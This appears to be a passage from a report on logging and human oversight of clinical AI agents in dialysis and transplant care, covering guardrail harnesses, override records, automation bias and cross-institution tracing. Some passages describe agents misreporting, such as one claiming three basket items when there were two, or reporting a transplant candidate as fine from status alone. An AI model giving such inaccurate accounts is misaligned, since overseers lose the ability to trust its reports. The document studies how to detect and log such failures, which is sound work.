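The agent can act only through registered "skills". A skill is a packaged capability, such as estimating fracture risk, with a card stating its intended patients, required inputs, exclusions, known failures and need for human review. The paper's worked example is osteoporosis. In dialysis, a proposal to lower a target weight from 72 to 71.5 kg might go through these steps:

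1. The agent submits the proposal in a fixed format, with the weights and blood pressures it used.
2. The harness looks up the skill for adjusting target weights and checks that the hospital has registered it for this kind of patient.
3. It checks that the inputs are complete, within a plausible range and from a known source.
4. It applies the hard clinical rules and checks that the patient's current place in the care pathway allows the change. If another change is still awaiting approval, for instance, it stops here.
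5. It sends the proposal to the nephrologist, who confirms, changes or rejects it.

Every check (or "guardrail") needs a defined trigger, a response, an owner and an entry in the audit log. If a rule blocks 40 proposals in a week, its owner has to find out whether the agent has deteriorated or the threshold is wrong. Without an owner, the rule can go on blocking proposals for months.

The log also records the versions of the skill and the rules, the clinician's action and the time, so a reviewer can compare what the agent proposed with what the harness allowed. If the agent proposed something dangerous, it needs attention even if the harness stopped the proposal and the patient was safe. If the harness allowed the proposal, the rules need attention too. Xu, Bao and colleagues want repeated overrides, or signs of declining performance, to trigger alerts, restrictions or suspension of a skill.

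The proposal has not yet been tested in patient care. Its nine osteoporosis skills are a specification, and Xu, Bao and colleagues say the harness cannot make an unvalidated model safe. They also acknowledge that a technically correct check can fail if it burdens staff with alerts, and that a complete audit trail can be unusable.

The log stores the input data as hashes, so a hospital would also have to keep copies of the data for investigations. The harness can test only the rules that someone thought to write. For example, the mistyped 72.8 kg would pass a check for a plausible adult weight, but a rule comparing the gain since the last session with the patient's usual gain would have caught it.

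### Altered donor criteria at Memorial Hermann

A hidden constraint can arise without AI, as it did in the liver transplant programme at Memorial Hermann-Texas Medical Center in Houston. Federal inspectors reviewed the records of 14 patients there in April 2024. Becker's Hospital Review's *New details emerge in Memorial Hermann transplant probe* reports that 12 had improper changes to their records in the national transplant database. A surgeon had often narrowed a patient's donor criteria at about the time the patient became ill, and nobody told the patients.

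One candidate was in hospital with sepsis. The new criteria allowed only a donor under 6 years old who weighed between 70 and 200 pounds (32 to 91 kg). The candidate's record did not return to less restrictive criteria for months.

Programmes sometimes stop considering very sick patients for a time, but the accepted way is to make them formally inactive after a review. These patients kept their active status. Law & Crime's *Doctor blocked patients from organ transplants by 'manipulating' donor criteria* quotes Sanjay Kulkarni, vice chair of the national transplant system's ethics committee, describing candidates with impossible criteria as "functionally inactive".

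A grand jury indicted the surgeon on 14 January 2026 on five counts of making false statements in health care matters, covering five patients between March 2023 and March 2024. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas said in its announcement, *Houston transplant doctor indicted for making false statements in patients' medical records*, that the patients, their families and other members of the care team allegedly did not know about the false information. CBS News' *Renowned Houston surgeon allegedly faked records to block patients' liver transplants* reports that three of the five patients died and two received transplants at other hospitals. One patient was allegedly ineligible for organ offers for about 149 days and another for about 69.

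The surgeon's lawyer disputes the indictment, saying that everything the surgeon did was lawful and in good faith. ABC13's *Former surgeon accused of altering patient records says he did it* (2026) describes a motion to dismiss in which the surgeon acknowledges changing the criteria for five patients. According to the motion, they were not healthy enough for a transplant, and he kept them on the active list until their health improved. In the latest available report, *Former Memorial Hermann transplant physician accused of falsifying patient records* (Parker, Saavedra and Martinez, 2026), he was due back in federal court on 20 August. Neither a ruling on the motion nor a verdict appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

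### The guidance in force at the time

The motion also says the changes were consistent with guidance from the COVID-19 pandemic. HRSA (2025), the federal agency that oversees organ transplantation, quoted such guidance in a December 2025 letter to the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national waiting list.

In April 2020, the OPTN told programmes that they could stop offers to a candidate because of COVID-19 by making the candidate inactive or by narrowing the donor criteria. For the second option, it recommended a minimum donor age of 98 and a maximum of 99, which would keep the candidate active and accumulating waiting time. The text remained on the OPTN's website until at least September 2024, and HRSA knew of no later guidance on whether the practice was still acceptable.

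Many programmes used it. HRSA found the range of 98 to 99 in over 700 active registrations at 16 centres in 2024 and 2025. An OPTN committee investigated nine programmes in 2024. Five cited the 2020 message, and all the centres that responded said they had acted deliberately so that patients would keep accumulating waiting time. The letter does not name Memorial Hermann.

A reviewer who saw only a donor range of 98 to 99 might therefore accuse a clinician of sabotage for following official advice, or excuse a change that the advice never covered. To avoid both mistakes, the reviewer needs the guidance in force on the day and the reason for the change. A colleague could recognise the range of 98 to 99 because it had a published meaning. The criteria for the patient with sepsis did not match that range, but the court must decide whether the guidance could justify the changes in the indictment.

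On 3 April 2026, the OPTN withdrew the guidance in a notice titled *Discontinuation of COVID-Era Practice Regarding Waitlist Screening Parameters* and told programmes to use formal inactive status. It also promised to review waiting-list settings regularly. The same donor range would now break an explicit rule, so a log that records the setting but not the date of the guidance would mislead anyone comparing a case from 2023 with one from 2026.

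### What a log of changes would have exposed

A log of every change to donor criteria could have recorded the old and new values, who made the change, when and why, and how many offers had been screened out since. A coordinator reading the entry for the patient with sepsis would then have seen an active candidate whose criteria almost no donor could meet. Entries across patients would have shown the same account narrowing criteria around the time patients fell ill.

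Software could have caught some of this during data entry. HRSA's preliminary test flags any adult candidate with a maximum donor age under 20, so it would have flagged the patient with sepsis if that patient was an adult. HRSA says the national system can already enforce hard limits and show warnings, and that adding more should take little effort. HRSA's tests found 104 suspect registrations on 1 September 2025, 74 of them active. Some may have been clinically justified, which is a reason to ask the team before blocking an entry.

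The speed of the check also matters. A monthly review would have found the 149-day listing within about 30 days. But another patient in the indictment died two days after the surgeon allegedly entered the restrictive criteria. Only an immediate message to a second person could have prompted a question in time, and even then a suitable liver might not have become available.

The log would not have shown why the surgeon made the changes. The reason field might have been blank or said "too ill for transplant", which a reviewer would have to check against the chart. The log also could not have shown whether the surgeon would have accepted any of the offers the criteria screened out.

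Someone would also have had to review the log. Inspectors identified the changes afterwards, so some record of them must already have existed. HRSA describes another centre where a staff member's leave interrupted the usual audits, and two candidates stayed blocked for longer than intended. At Memorial Hermann, the OPTN's investigation found poor communication between teams and a retaliatory environment, according to Bay News 9's *Memorial Hermann Hospital receives severe sanctions for organ transplant scandal* (2025). A coordinator who fears retaliation may see a strange entry and say nothing, so alerts about such changes should also go to someone outside the surgeon's chain of command.

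A candidate on a transplant waiting list may be marked "active" but receive no offers in practice because their donor criteria screen out the available donors. An agent that checks only the status could make this problem worse by reporting that all is well. Its log should include whether the candidate could in practice receive offers, which the agent could estimate from how many recent donors the criteria had screened out. If the agent has permission to edit donor criteria, the log should also name the person who requested each edit.

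### What to record when a clinician approves or overrides

After the scandal, Memorial Hermann began having two people validate database entries, and it introduced tighter access, more documentation and audits. A second person can catch a mistake or an improper change, but only by checking the facts independently. If the second person signs just because a colleague already has, the record will contain two approvals even though perhaps nobody reviewed the entry.

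An agent's proposals raise the same problem many times a day. For every approval, the log should contain:

- what was on the clinician's screen, including warnings and anything hidden behind a link
- when the proposal appeared, when the clinician responded and which supporting data the clinician opened
- the clinician's role, and whether the software had preselected "approve"
- any change to the proposal, with the values before and after
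- the reason for a change or rejection, if the clinician gave one

In the October case, the proposal appeared at 07:02 and the nurse approved it at 07:06. Four minutes is ample time to check a subtraction, but the nurse may have spent it connecting the patient to the machine, so a long interval is weak evidence of review. A very short interval is more informative because it can show that no review took place. A nurse who approves 12 proposals in 20 seconds has not compared them with the charts.

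The nurse could have checked the figures on the screen carefully and found nothing wrong, because the arithmetic was correct. The screen did not show the patient's previous weight or usual weight gain, which would have raised doubts. So the nurse approved the arithmetic at most, and the software's display was partly at fault.

Thongprayoon and colleagues regard overrides as a normal part of safe collaboration and want clinicians to be able to interrupt, change or reject an agent's action with minimal friction. Asking for a reason adds friction, and if staff must choose one from a menu, they may pick whichever option closes the window fastest. The software can record the changed values automatically and ask for a reason only when changes are large or frequent.

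Recording why a clinician changed the agent's proposal is worth some effort because different reasons call for different fixes. Suppose the agent proposes removing 3.3 litres of fluid and a nurse reduces this to 2.6. The nurse may know that the scale is faulty, which calls for a new scale; that the patient had cramps last time, which calls for better retrieval of notes; or that the patient has to leave an hour early, which calls for no change to the agent. Counting all three as errors by the agent would make it look worse than it is. If developers then trained the next version on these overrides, it might learn to remove too little fluid from everyone.

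### Whether an approval shows review

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it properly. Xu, Bao and colleagues list it among the risks their safeguards address, but neither their paper nor the nephrology review measures how clinicians respond to an agent's proposals. A high approval rate would not show whether clinicians had checked the proposals properly.

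Imagine 1,000 proposals, of which 30 are wrong. Three invented reviewers handle the same set:

| Reviewer | Right proposals approved (of 970) | Wrong proposals approved (of 30) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks carefully and catches 24 errors | 970 | 6 | 97.6% |
| Approves everything | 970 | 30 | 100% |
| Rejects 24 proposals at random | about 947 | about 29 | 97.6% |

The careful reviewer and the random one have the same approval rate and differ only in how many wrong proposals they approve. To count those, a hospital needs to know which proposals were wrong. It could have specialists re-examine a sample without seeing the original decision, or give staff simulated cases with planted errors. At this error rate, a nurse with 200 approvals will have seen only about six errors, too few to judge that nurse fairly, so counting wrong approvals suits whole units better than individuals.

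The Clinical Harness proposal includes a "silent deployment" stage, in which the software runs without showing anyone its output and records how often its proposals differ from what clinicians do. Xu, Bao and colleagues intend this mainly as a safety test, but it could also help to measure automation bias. Suppose clinicians choose the same dose as the agent 80% of the time during this stage, then accept 96% of its proposals once they can see them. The 16-point difference would suggest that seeing the proposals changes many decisions. Some of those changes will be improvements, because the agent may detect things that a busy clinician misses. Specialists would have to examine the cases to find out how many were mistakes that the clinician would not have made alone.

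Anaemia treatment in dialysis would be a good place to try this, since clinics already use a certified tool that recommends doses. Acceptance would need a careful definition. If the tool recommends cutting a dose by 25% and the physician cuts it by 20%, a yes-or-no measure counts this as a rejection, although the two doses are close. The log should therefore store both the recommended and the prescribed dose, so that analysts can see the size and direction of each change.

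Physicians are more likely to reject a recommended dose when a patient is bleeding or has an infection, and such patients tend to respond worse to any dose. Comparing patients' later haemoglobin (the blood measure that the treatment is meant to raise) after accepted and rejected doses would therefore not show whether the physician or the agent was right. A fairer comparison would use patients with similar recent results and recommendations, and would need the physician's reason for each rejection.

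## Linking actions to outcomes across sessions, teams and institutions

The effects of a fluid removal proposal often appear within one or two dialysis sessions. But after a transplant, harm can build up over weeks from a dose change, a prescription written at another hospital and a laboratory result that nobody read. Even if each institution logs its own part perfectly, a reviewer has to work out which entries belong together.

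### An invented transplant case

The following case is invented. A patient received a kidney seven months ago and takes 3 mg of tacrolimus twice a day. The transplant centre's target range for the blood level is 7 to 9 ng/ml. An agent at the centre monitors the levels and drafts dose changes, which a pharmacist approves or rejects.

| Date and place | Event | Recorded link to an earlier event |
|---|---|---|
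| 2 November, transplant centre | The level is 5.8. The agent drafts an increase to 3.5 mg twice a day and opens a check for a new level, with no deadline | To the blood result |
| 2 November, transplant centre | The pharmacist approves the draft | To the draft |
| 5 November, local hospital | A physician starts an azole antifungal for thrush in the gullet and writes "transplant centre to monitor tacrolimus" in the summary | None |
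| 9 November, outside laboratory | The level is 17.0. The laboratory returns it without the centre's order number, so software files it in a coordinator's inbox and not under the agent's check | Patient's name and date of birth |
| 9–16 November, transplant centre | The coordinator is on leave and nobody covers the inbox | None |
| 16 November, transplant centre | The patient arrives with a tremor. Creatinine has risen from 1.3 to 2.4 mg/dl, a sign of falling kidney function | Patient number |
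| 17 November, transplant centre | The local hospital's summary arrives | Patient's name and date of birth |

Azole antifungals block an enzyme that breaks down tacrolimus, so its blood level can rise steeply on an unchanged dose. Transplant teams often cut the tacrolimus dose when a patient starts an azole. High tacrolimus levels narrow the blood vessels in the kidney, which raises creatinine. But this patient had also drunk very little for days because swallowing hurt, and dehydration raises creatinine too.

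As of 16 November, the centre's own log records a dose increase, a drug level nearly three times as high a week later, and kidney damage. A reviewer who had only this log would probably blame the agent.

### The argument for traceability

The case for linking such records rests on four premises:

1. Outcomes in kidney care depend on many decisions spread over time.
2. No single party's record contains all of them.
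3. Without links between the records, nobody can reliably find the decision that mattered most.
4. Finding it is necessary for learning and for accountability.

Thongprayoon and colleagues point out that dialysis treatment needs continual adjustment, often between clinical encounters, and that transplant care crosses institutional boundaries.

Kidney function can also fall because of rejection, infection or dehydration, regardless of anyone's decisions. Because of this confounding, an investigator who starts from a list of linked decisions may blame one that did no harm. Links make other explanations easier to test, but they don't remove that risk. In the invented case, the reviewer needs the dates of the antifungal, the high level and the poor fluid intake to judge how much each contributed. The reviewer should also be free to conclude that no decision made much difference.

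The main objection to linking the records of several parties is cost. Hospitals could instead ask each other for documents after a serious event, which would be far cheaper than linking everything in advance. This may be good enough for rare disasters, provided the investigator knows whom to ask. The transplant centre, however, did not learn from any document that another hospital was involved until 12 days after the antifungal started.

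Agreeing on how to exchange order numbers between institutions can be expensive, even though storing them costs almost nothing. Noori and colleagues point out that one health system can adopt MedLog alone, but analysis across sites requires shared interfaces among health record vendors, AI vendors and hospitals. It would make sense to start with a few risky actions, such as changes to tacrolimus.

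Links can also worsen hindsight bias. A reviewer who follows a chain back from an injury already knows the outcome, so a reasonable decision can look careless. A similar problem arose in the tetanus deployment in Ho Chi Minh City. A study clinician dismissed or was unsure about five alerts for one patient that came within six hours before the disease reached its most severe grade. Noori and colleagues later counted these five as valid and another 20, which came at other times, as false, but the clinician had to judge each alert without knowing how it would be classified.

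A hospital can reduce this bias by showing the reviewer only what the record contained at the time of each decision. This requires accurate timestamps and links in the same records that create the bias.

A hospital may be able to learn without identifying a decisive step. The Bern team counted the alarms from its intensive care model and found that 16.5% came within an hour of admission, when physicians were already paying close attention. It stopped sending physicians those alarms, a decision that did not require tracing any individual patient's history.

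Counts like these work well for common events. But a transplant centre might see only a few accidents with tacrolimus and antifungals in a year, too few to show a trend, and a patient who asks why a kidney failed needs an answer about that particular case. Some statistics also depend on links. The New York team found that its model ranked patients less accurately during severe weather only after joining its log of predicted missed appointments to National Weather Service records. The fourth premise is therefore too strong. Hospitals need links to explain individual cases and rare events, but they can learn plenty about common events without finding a decisive step.

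### Identifiers and clocks

Within one institution, most links between records rely on four identifiers. A run identifier groups the model calls and calculations that produced the agent's draft. A parent identifier points to the entry that led to the current one, so the approval links to the draft and the draft to the blood result. The order number connects the draft to the prescription and the follow-up test, and the patient number links all records about one person.

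A run identifier links only the entries within a single run. If the agent reviews a new level on 9 November, it starts a new run, so the log needs a parent identifier or an order number to connect that review to the decision of 2 November. The same problem comes up at every dialysis session. If an agent proposes a new target weight on Monday and the patient's blood pressure drops sharply on Friday, Friday's entry should cite the order that set the target.

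Times can fill in for missing identifiers if the clocks agree. If a laboratory's clock runs 20 minutes slow, a result that arrived ten minutes after a decision will appear to have arrived ten minutes before it, and a reviewer may wrongly conclude that the agent ignored it. Computers avoid this by regularly correcting their clocks against a shared time server. Entries also need a time zone. American clocks went back on Sunday 1 November 2026, so 01:30 occurred twice that night, which matters for a clinic that runs dialysis overnight. Parent identifiers are safer than times here, because a draft that cites a blood result must have come after it, even if the recorded times suggest otherwise.

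Outcomes are harder to link than drafts and approvals, because often nobody records what an outcome followed from. Noori and colleagues suggest several ways to make the link afterwards, including a clinician's statement, closeness in time, an automated search and a statistical comparison designed to imitate a trial. They also allow the log to record how strong each link is. The pharmacist's statement that the level of 17.0 prompted a dose cut is much better evidence than the cut coming an hour later, and the log should not present the two as equal.

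### PROV and FHIR

Institutions can exchange links more easily if they describe them in the same way. PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, provides a general vocabulary with three basic terms. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a blood result or a draft order. An activity uses some entities and produces others. An agent is responsible for an activity and can be a person, an organisation or software, so a pharmacist is also an agent in this sense.

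The invented case looks like this in outline, with dotted lines where no record held the link:

```
level 5.8 --> drafting --> draft order --> approval --> tacrolimus 3.5 mg

.

.
thrush --> prescribing --> antifungal . . . . . . . . . . > level 17.0

.

.

creatinine 2.4
```

Noori and colleagues map MedLog onto this vocabulary by treating each record as an entity, each model call as an activity, and users and models as agents.

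Health systems commonly exchange data in FHIR, a format published by the standards organisation HL7. FHIR has two types of record for this purpose, which HL7 distinguishes in PROV's terms. A Provenance record is for creating or updating data, while an AuditEvent is for using data and for all other activity. The system should write an AuditEvent when the agent reads the level of 5.8, and a Provenance record when the pharmacist's approval creates a prescription. The prescription may have one Provenance record and dozens of AuditEvents, because the agent opens many parts of the chart before it drafts anything.

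HL7's Provenance record has fields for most of what a reviewer would want to trace: the item created, the items used to create it, when the activity happened, when it was recorded, the policy that applied, the order it was based on, and the people or software involved. Another field names the party on whose behalf someone acted, so it can be used to show that the software acted for the transplant centre. For systems that follow certain record-management standards, HL7 describes an AuditEvent for every entry in a record, and also a Provenance record when the content is new or changed.

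HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a guide for trial use, adds a version of Provenance for AI that records the model, the data it received and what it produced. A person reading the chart should be able to see first that AI was involved, and then look up the details. One of the guide's examples, *Provenance AI Generated Lab Results*, describes laboratory results that an AI system extracted from a PDF. Transplant centres could use such a record when outside results reach them as documents, because a reviewer could then check whether the laboratory or the software got a number wrong.

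It is still hard to show from these records that something did not happen. If nobody opens the level of 17.0, there is no AuditEvent for opening it, but an auditor can conclude that nobody opened it only if the logging was complete. A better solution is to record what is expected, for example "new tacrolimus level due 9 November, pharmacist P-12 responsible". That entry stays open until someone attaches a result, so by 10 November the centre would have had an overdue task in its records and a person to ask about it.

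### Where links break

Links between actions and outcomes are most likely to break when a patient moves between institutions, because each institution uses its own patient numbers. Matching records by name and date of birth usually works, but it can fail if the patient changes their name after marriage or someone makes a typing error.

A dialysis clinic sees a waiting-list candidate about three times a week, while the transplant centre may see them once a year. If the clinic's agent records an infected catheter, the transplant centre needs to know before it accepts a kidney for that patient. A scanned letter would tell a coordinator about the infection, but software could not easily link it to the clinic's original entry or to the centre's later decision to refuse an offer.

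Late documents are the usual weak point between a local hospital and a transplant centre. The centre should keep the sender's document number so that, if the hospital later corrects an antifungal dose, the centre can attach the correction to the original, as Pissarra and Souza require of their evidence store.

Information also has to travel back to the dialysis clinic if a transplanted kidney fails. The patient may return with a list of drugs and no explanation of the doses. An agent at the clinic could mistake a low tacrolimus dose for an oversight and propose raising it, even though the transplant centre had deliberately lowered it after a toxic level.

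Whoever replies to a request should include the requester's own reference number, which would prevent many of these breaks. In the invented case, the laboratory left the number out, so its result was not linked to the agent's open check.

### Which step was decisive

Researchers who study failures in AI agents have a formal test for whether a step was decisive. As Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, describe it, one replaces a single action with a feasible correct one, leaves everything before it unchanged, and runs the system again from that point. If the task now succeeds, the original action was a decisive error. When several actions qualify, the earliest is the root cause:

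$$t^* = \min\{t : Z(\tilde{\tau}_t) = 1\}$$

Here $\tilde{\tau}_t$ is the new run after correcting step $t$, and $Z$ is 1 if that run succeeds and 0 if it fails.

Nobody can rerun a patient's treatment, so in the transplant case the test has to rely on clinical judgement and arithmetic. If the level rises in proportion to the dose, the agent's dose increase alone would have raised it from 5.8 to about 6.8. The measured level of 17.0 is 2.5 times that, which is a rough estimate of the antifungal's effect. With the antifungal but without the dose increase, the level would have been about 14.5 (2.5 × 5.8).

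| Corrected step | Probable result | Would it have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| The dose stays at 3 mg | The level is about 14.5 on 9 November | Probably not |
| The local physician calls the transplant centre before starting the antifungal | The centre cuts the dose in advance and measures the level sooner | Probably |
| The laboratory includes the order number | The agent matches the result to its check and alerts the pharmacist on 9 November | Probably most of it |
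| A colleague covers the inbox | The team cuts the dose a week earlier | Probably most of it |

Several steps qualify because the harm required all of these failures, so correcting any one of them would have prevented it. The rule of taking the earliest then selects the phone call that the physician did not make. Jin and colleagues need a single answer for each failed run because they train software to find it. A hospital does not need a single answer, and repairing only the earliest fault would be a mistake because the same unattended inbox could harm the next patient.

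The answer also depends on how the hospital defines harm. If it counts any level above 15 as a failure, keeping the dose at 3 mg would have prevented it, because the level would have been 14.5. The agent's draft would then count as the root cause, even though raising the dose was a reasonable response to a level of 5.8. Investigators should therefore define harm before they look for a decisive step.

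A step can be identified as the root cause only if it is on the list of candidates. The agent's check had no deadline, a choice its designers may have made months earlier. With a deadline of 9 November, the agent could have reported the missing result the next day. Adding the designers' choice to the list would move the root cause back to them. Jin and colleagues consider only actions by AI models as candidates, which suits their purpose, but applying their test unchanged to this case would exclude the physician, the laboratory and the inbox.

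Sometimes no step counts as decisive under this test. Suppose the local hospital had also prescribed a painkiller that would have damaged the kidney on its own. Correcting the tacrolimus level alone would not have saved the kidney, and neither would withholding the painkiller alone, so neither step would count as decisive, although both would still be faults.

The patient's dehydration makes the table less certain. The team would probably give fluids and cut the tacrolimus dose on the same day, so nobody could tell from a later fall in creatinine which problem had mattered more. Engineers could still test part of the chain by replaying the agent's decision with the antifungal added to its medication list. If the agent still proposed an increase in most runs, sharing prescriptions between the hospitals would not have been enough to prevent this.

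### Shared responsibility

A person can take a decisive step without being at fault. The pharmacist approved a dose that was sensible given the information available. The coordinator was entitled to go on leave, and the centre was responsible for arranging cover. The physician recognised the interaction and asked for monitoring, but the document containing the request took 12 days to arrive.

In HL7's FHIR model, an agent's responsibility depends on how it participated in an activity. One record can therefore list the software that drafted an order, the pharmacist who approved it and the institution that both acted for. The record establishes who did what, but the hospitals would have to determine from their policies and agreements whether someone had a duty to do more. If no agreement says who adjusts tacrolimus when another hospital starts an interacting drug, the missing agreement may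 be the most important finding.

When three institutions contribute to a failure, each can easily leave the fix to the others, so the review should name who is responsible for each fix. The local hospital could require a phone call before anyone starts an interacting drug, the laboratory could return order numbers, and the transplant centre could arrange cover for inboxes and add deadlines to the agent's checks.

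### What followed the alarms in Bern

Even complete links establish only the order of events. The Bern deployment is a good example because the researchers had precise times for both the model's alarms and the lactate tests.

Noori and colleagues asked whether staff tested lactate more often after an alarm for circulatory failure. They included only alarms that came after at least eight hours without one, and compared them with randomly chosen alarm-free moments from the same patient within a 72-hour window around the alarm. Staff tested lactate within four hours after 74% of alarms and 60% of comparison moments. After adjustment for the time since the last test, the hazard ratio was 1.84 (95% confidence interval 1.29 to 2.62). At any moment in those four hours, a patient not yet tested was therefore 84% more likely to be tested if there had been an alarm.

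Physicians may have ordered the tests to check the alarms, but a patient's falling blood pressure could also have set off the alarm and worried the physician enough to order the test anyway. Noori and colleagues make this point and do not claim that the alarms caused the tests. Comparing each patient with themselves removes lasting differences between patients, but not hour-to-hour changes such as a drop in blood pressure.

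A better comparison may be possible because the deployment was part of a randomised trial in which units switched between periods with and without alarms. The MedLog records, however, came only from patients whose clinicians received alarms. If the software also calculated alarms silently during the other periods, researchers could compare testing after alarms that staff saw with testing after alarms they did not see. The model would have classed both groups of patients as deteriorating, so any remaining difference in testing would be much stronger evidence that the alarms themselves changed staff behaviour.

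It would still not show whether the additional tests helped anyone. The tests could also affect the model's risk scores, which fell as lactate results aged. An alarm that prompts a new test could keep the next scores higher than they would otherwise have been, so the log would contain a feedback loop between the model and the clinician.

### Organ-offer records as an existing log

The US transplant system already has a log that spans institutions. When a donor kidney becomes available, a national computer system produces a ranked list of candidates, called a match run. An organ procurement organisation, the agency that recovers and places organs, offers the kidney to the candidates' transplant centres in the order of the list. If a centre refuses the kidney on a candidate's behalf, it selects a code for the reason.

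Researchers can link refusals of kidney offers to later outcomes. *The impact of simultaneous batch turn downs and targeted kidney utilization decisions* used match runs from 2015 to 2018 together with national data on donors, candidates, transplants and one-year outcomes, all under encrypted identifiers. A country can therefore link decisions at many hospitals to later outcomes, at least for one well-defined kind of decision.

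When the OPTN planned its revision of the refusal codes, it reported complaints that they were outdated and vague, and that some covered several reasons at once. New codes took effect in December 2021, and *24-Month Post-Implementation Monitoring Report* (Zehner, 2024) compared kidney refusals for about two years before and after the change.

| Reason for refusing a kidney | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
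| Donor age or quality | 67.2% | Discontinued |
| Donor age alone | – | 4.7% |
| Kidney too long without blood supply, actual or projected | – | 21.4% |
| Unacceptable test results for the kidney | – | 15.4% |
| Donor's medical history | – | 11.6% |
| Unacceptable biopsy | – | 10.9% |
| Anatomical damage or defect | 4.2% | 9.8% |
| Other, with free text | 4.3% | 7.6% |

This is a clear improvement. A centre that cites a biopsy gives a reason that someone can check, whereas "donor age or quality" could mean almost anything. (Brazil still has the older problem: in *Analysis of outcomes and reasons for refusing organs*, 59% of the organs offered went unused because of "donor conditions", and the researchers could not establish the specific reason.)

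The most common new code, for the time a kidney spends in cold storage, accounted for 8.2% of refusals when a candidate in the first 666 places on the list eventually accepted the kidney, and for 23.5% when the kidney went further down. Offers take time, so each refusal can add to the delay that later centres cite. Reading the codes one at a time would miss cases where a centre far down the list gives an accurate reason for its own refusal but the underlying problem lies with hundreds of earlier refusals.

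Refusal times contain information that the codes lack. Guan, Neelam and colleagues (2025), in *Insights From Refusal Patterns for Deceased Donor Kidney Offers*, grouped refusals that a centre entered at the same moment. They reasoned that a centre refusing for several patients at once probably objects to the kidney, while a refusal for one patient more often concerns that patient. When a single centre had refused for several patients before surgeons cut off the donor's blood supply to recover the organs, 35% of the kidneys went unused. The figure was 12% when a single centre had refused for one patient, and 28% when no centre had refused by then.

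Intermediate entries can also mislead reviewers into counting refusals as acceptances. Centres often enter a "provisional yes" before deciding whether to accept an organ, and according to UNOS's *Three studies examine offer acceptance practices*, about 70% of these end in refusal.

Some of the most important decisions leave no refusal code. If a team narrows a candidate's donor criteria, as the surgeon at Memorial Hermann did, the centre may receive no offer to refuse. Zehner's analysis covers only organs that somebody eventually accepted, so it can't explain why other kidneys went unused. Centres gave "candidate refused" as the reason for only 7,162 of about 6.4 million kidney refusals (0.11%). The codes do not record whether anyone told the other candidates about the offer.

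Linked data also cannot show how a refusal affected the patient. The review *Risk Aversion, Organ Utilization and Changing Behavior* cites a study of 280,041 kidney candidates. Of those for whom a centre had declined at least one offer, about 30% later died or left the waiting list without a transplant. Some might have lived longer with the refused kidney, but others may have been too ill for any transplant, which may be why the centre refused.

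Organ procurement organisations can also skip candidates and offer a kidney out of sequence, usually with the stated aim of keeping it from going to waste. HCPLive (2026) reports 4,595 such transplants in 2024, 22.6% of all deceased-donor kidney transplants. OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* says the practice generally breaks allocation policy. It identifies these cases through five codes, including "Other (specify)".

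Some out-of-sequence kidney allocation is recorded only in free text, so counts based on the dedicated codes miss it. In *Underrecognition of Deceased Donor Kidney Out-of-sequence Allocation*, Tucker, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for transplants where the organisation had chosen "other" and then typed an explanation that clearly described skipping the list. The preprint, *Nonstandard coding of deceased-donor kidney out-of-sequence allocation leads to underrecognition*, reports 122 such transplants in 2021 and 430 in 2023, when they made up 12% of all out-of-sequence kidney transplants. Five organisations accounted for 66% of the 2023 cases. The OPTN has announced that it will audit the use of "other" and require a documented justification each time.

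Even a correct code may explain very little. *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out‐of‐Sequence Kidney Allocation*, a study of one centre's transplants, had no standardised information on why individual kidneys were allocated out of sequence, so the researchers could not tell whether a biopsy, a transport problem or a string of earlier refusals was responsible.

A transplant centre that lets an agent draft refusals could improve its records with little effort by having the agent log, alongside the refusal code, the projected hours in cold storage, the candidate's place on the list, the number of earlier refusals and the limit the centre applied. If the code was "too long without blood supply", a reviewer could then check whether the kidney had exceeded the centre's limit.

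## Reviewing the log: how well people and software find errors

A hospital can have a complete log of an accident and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. The person or software reviewing the log has to find the mistake, which may be one entry among hundreds, as in Decision2Care's logs, and the entries around it may all look reasonable.

### Reviewing one event

In this invented near miss, a dialysis machine removes 800 ml of fluid an hour from a patient and measures the patient's blood pressure every half hour. An agent reads the measurements and can send the nurse a routine message or a page.

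| Time | Blood pressure | What the agent did | What the nurse did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | 128/70 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 08:30 | 112/64 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 09:00 | 104/60 | Sent a routine message proposing 600 ml an hour | Did not open the message |
| 09:30 | 92/52 | Paged the nurse | Came at 09:32 and stopped fluid removal; the pressure recovered |

To limit hindsight bias, a reviewer should judge each entry before looking at the next. At 08:30, the fall from 128 to 112 was modest and might have gone no further.

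For each entry, the reviewer works out what information the agent had, what it did, whether it asked for help soon enough and how staff responded. At 09:00 the agent detected the problem and proposed a sensible change, but the nurse did not see its message. The reviewer then needs to check the rules in force that morning. If a rule allowed the agent to page the nurse only for pressures below 100, the agent followed it, and the clinic should change the rule, perhaps so that the agent also pages when a message stays unopened for ten minutes. If the agent was free to choose between a message and a page, the clinic should review how it makes that choice.

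The log doesn't show why the nurse left the message unopened, so the reviewer has to ask. The nurse may have been helping another patient, or may have stopped reading routine messages because the agent sends 60 a day.

A review that started from the outcome would probably have missed the problem, because the agent paged the nurse, who came, and the patient recovered. Near misses cause no injury that would prompt an investigation, so a clinic needs another way to find them, such as reviewing every session in which staff stopped fluid removal early.

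### What people miss in long traces

The trace of this near miss has only four rows, but most traces are far longer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people check an agent's work from its trace. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company and not clinicians, and the agent did web tasks such as comparing ticket prices.

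In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could see every step, with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six runs, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer.

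Another participant read in the trace that the agent had put three items in a shopping basket and believed it, although the basket held only two. A decision log should therefore store the health record's confirmation of an order next to the agent's account of placing it.

The second study tested three ways of shortening the trace. Participants saw a finished task and judged whether the answer was right.

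| Summary | Correct judgements when the answer was wrong | Correct judgements when the answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
| Short text with links to the evidence | 52% | 83% |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

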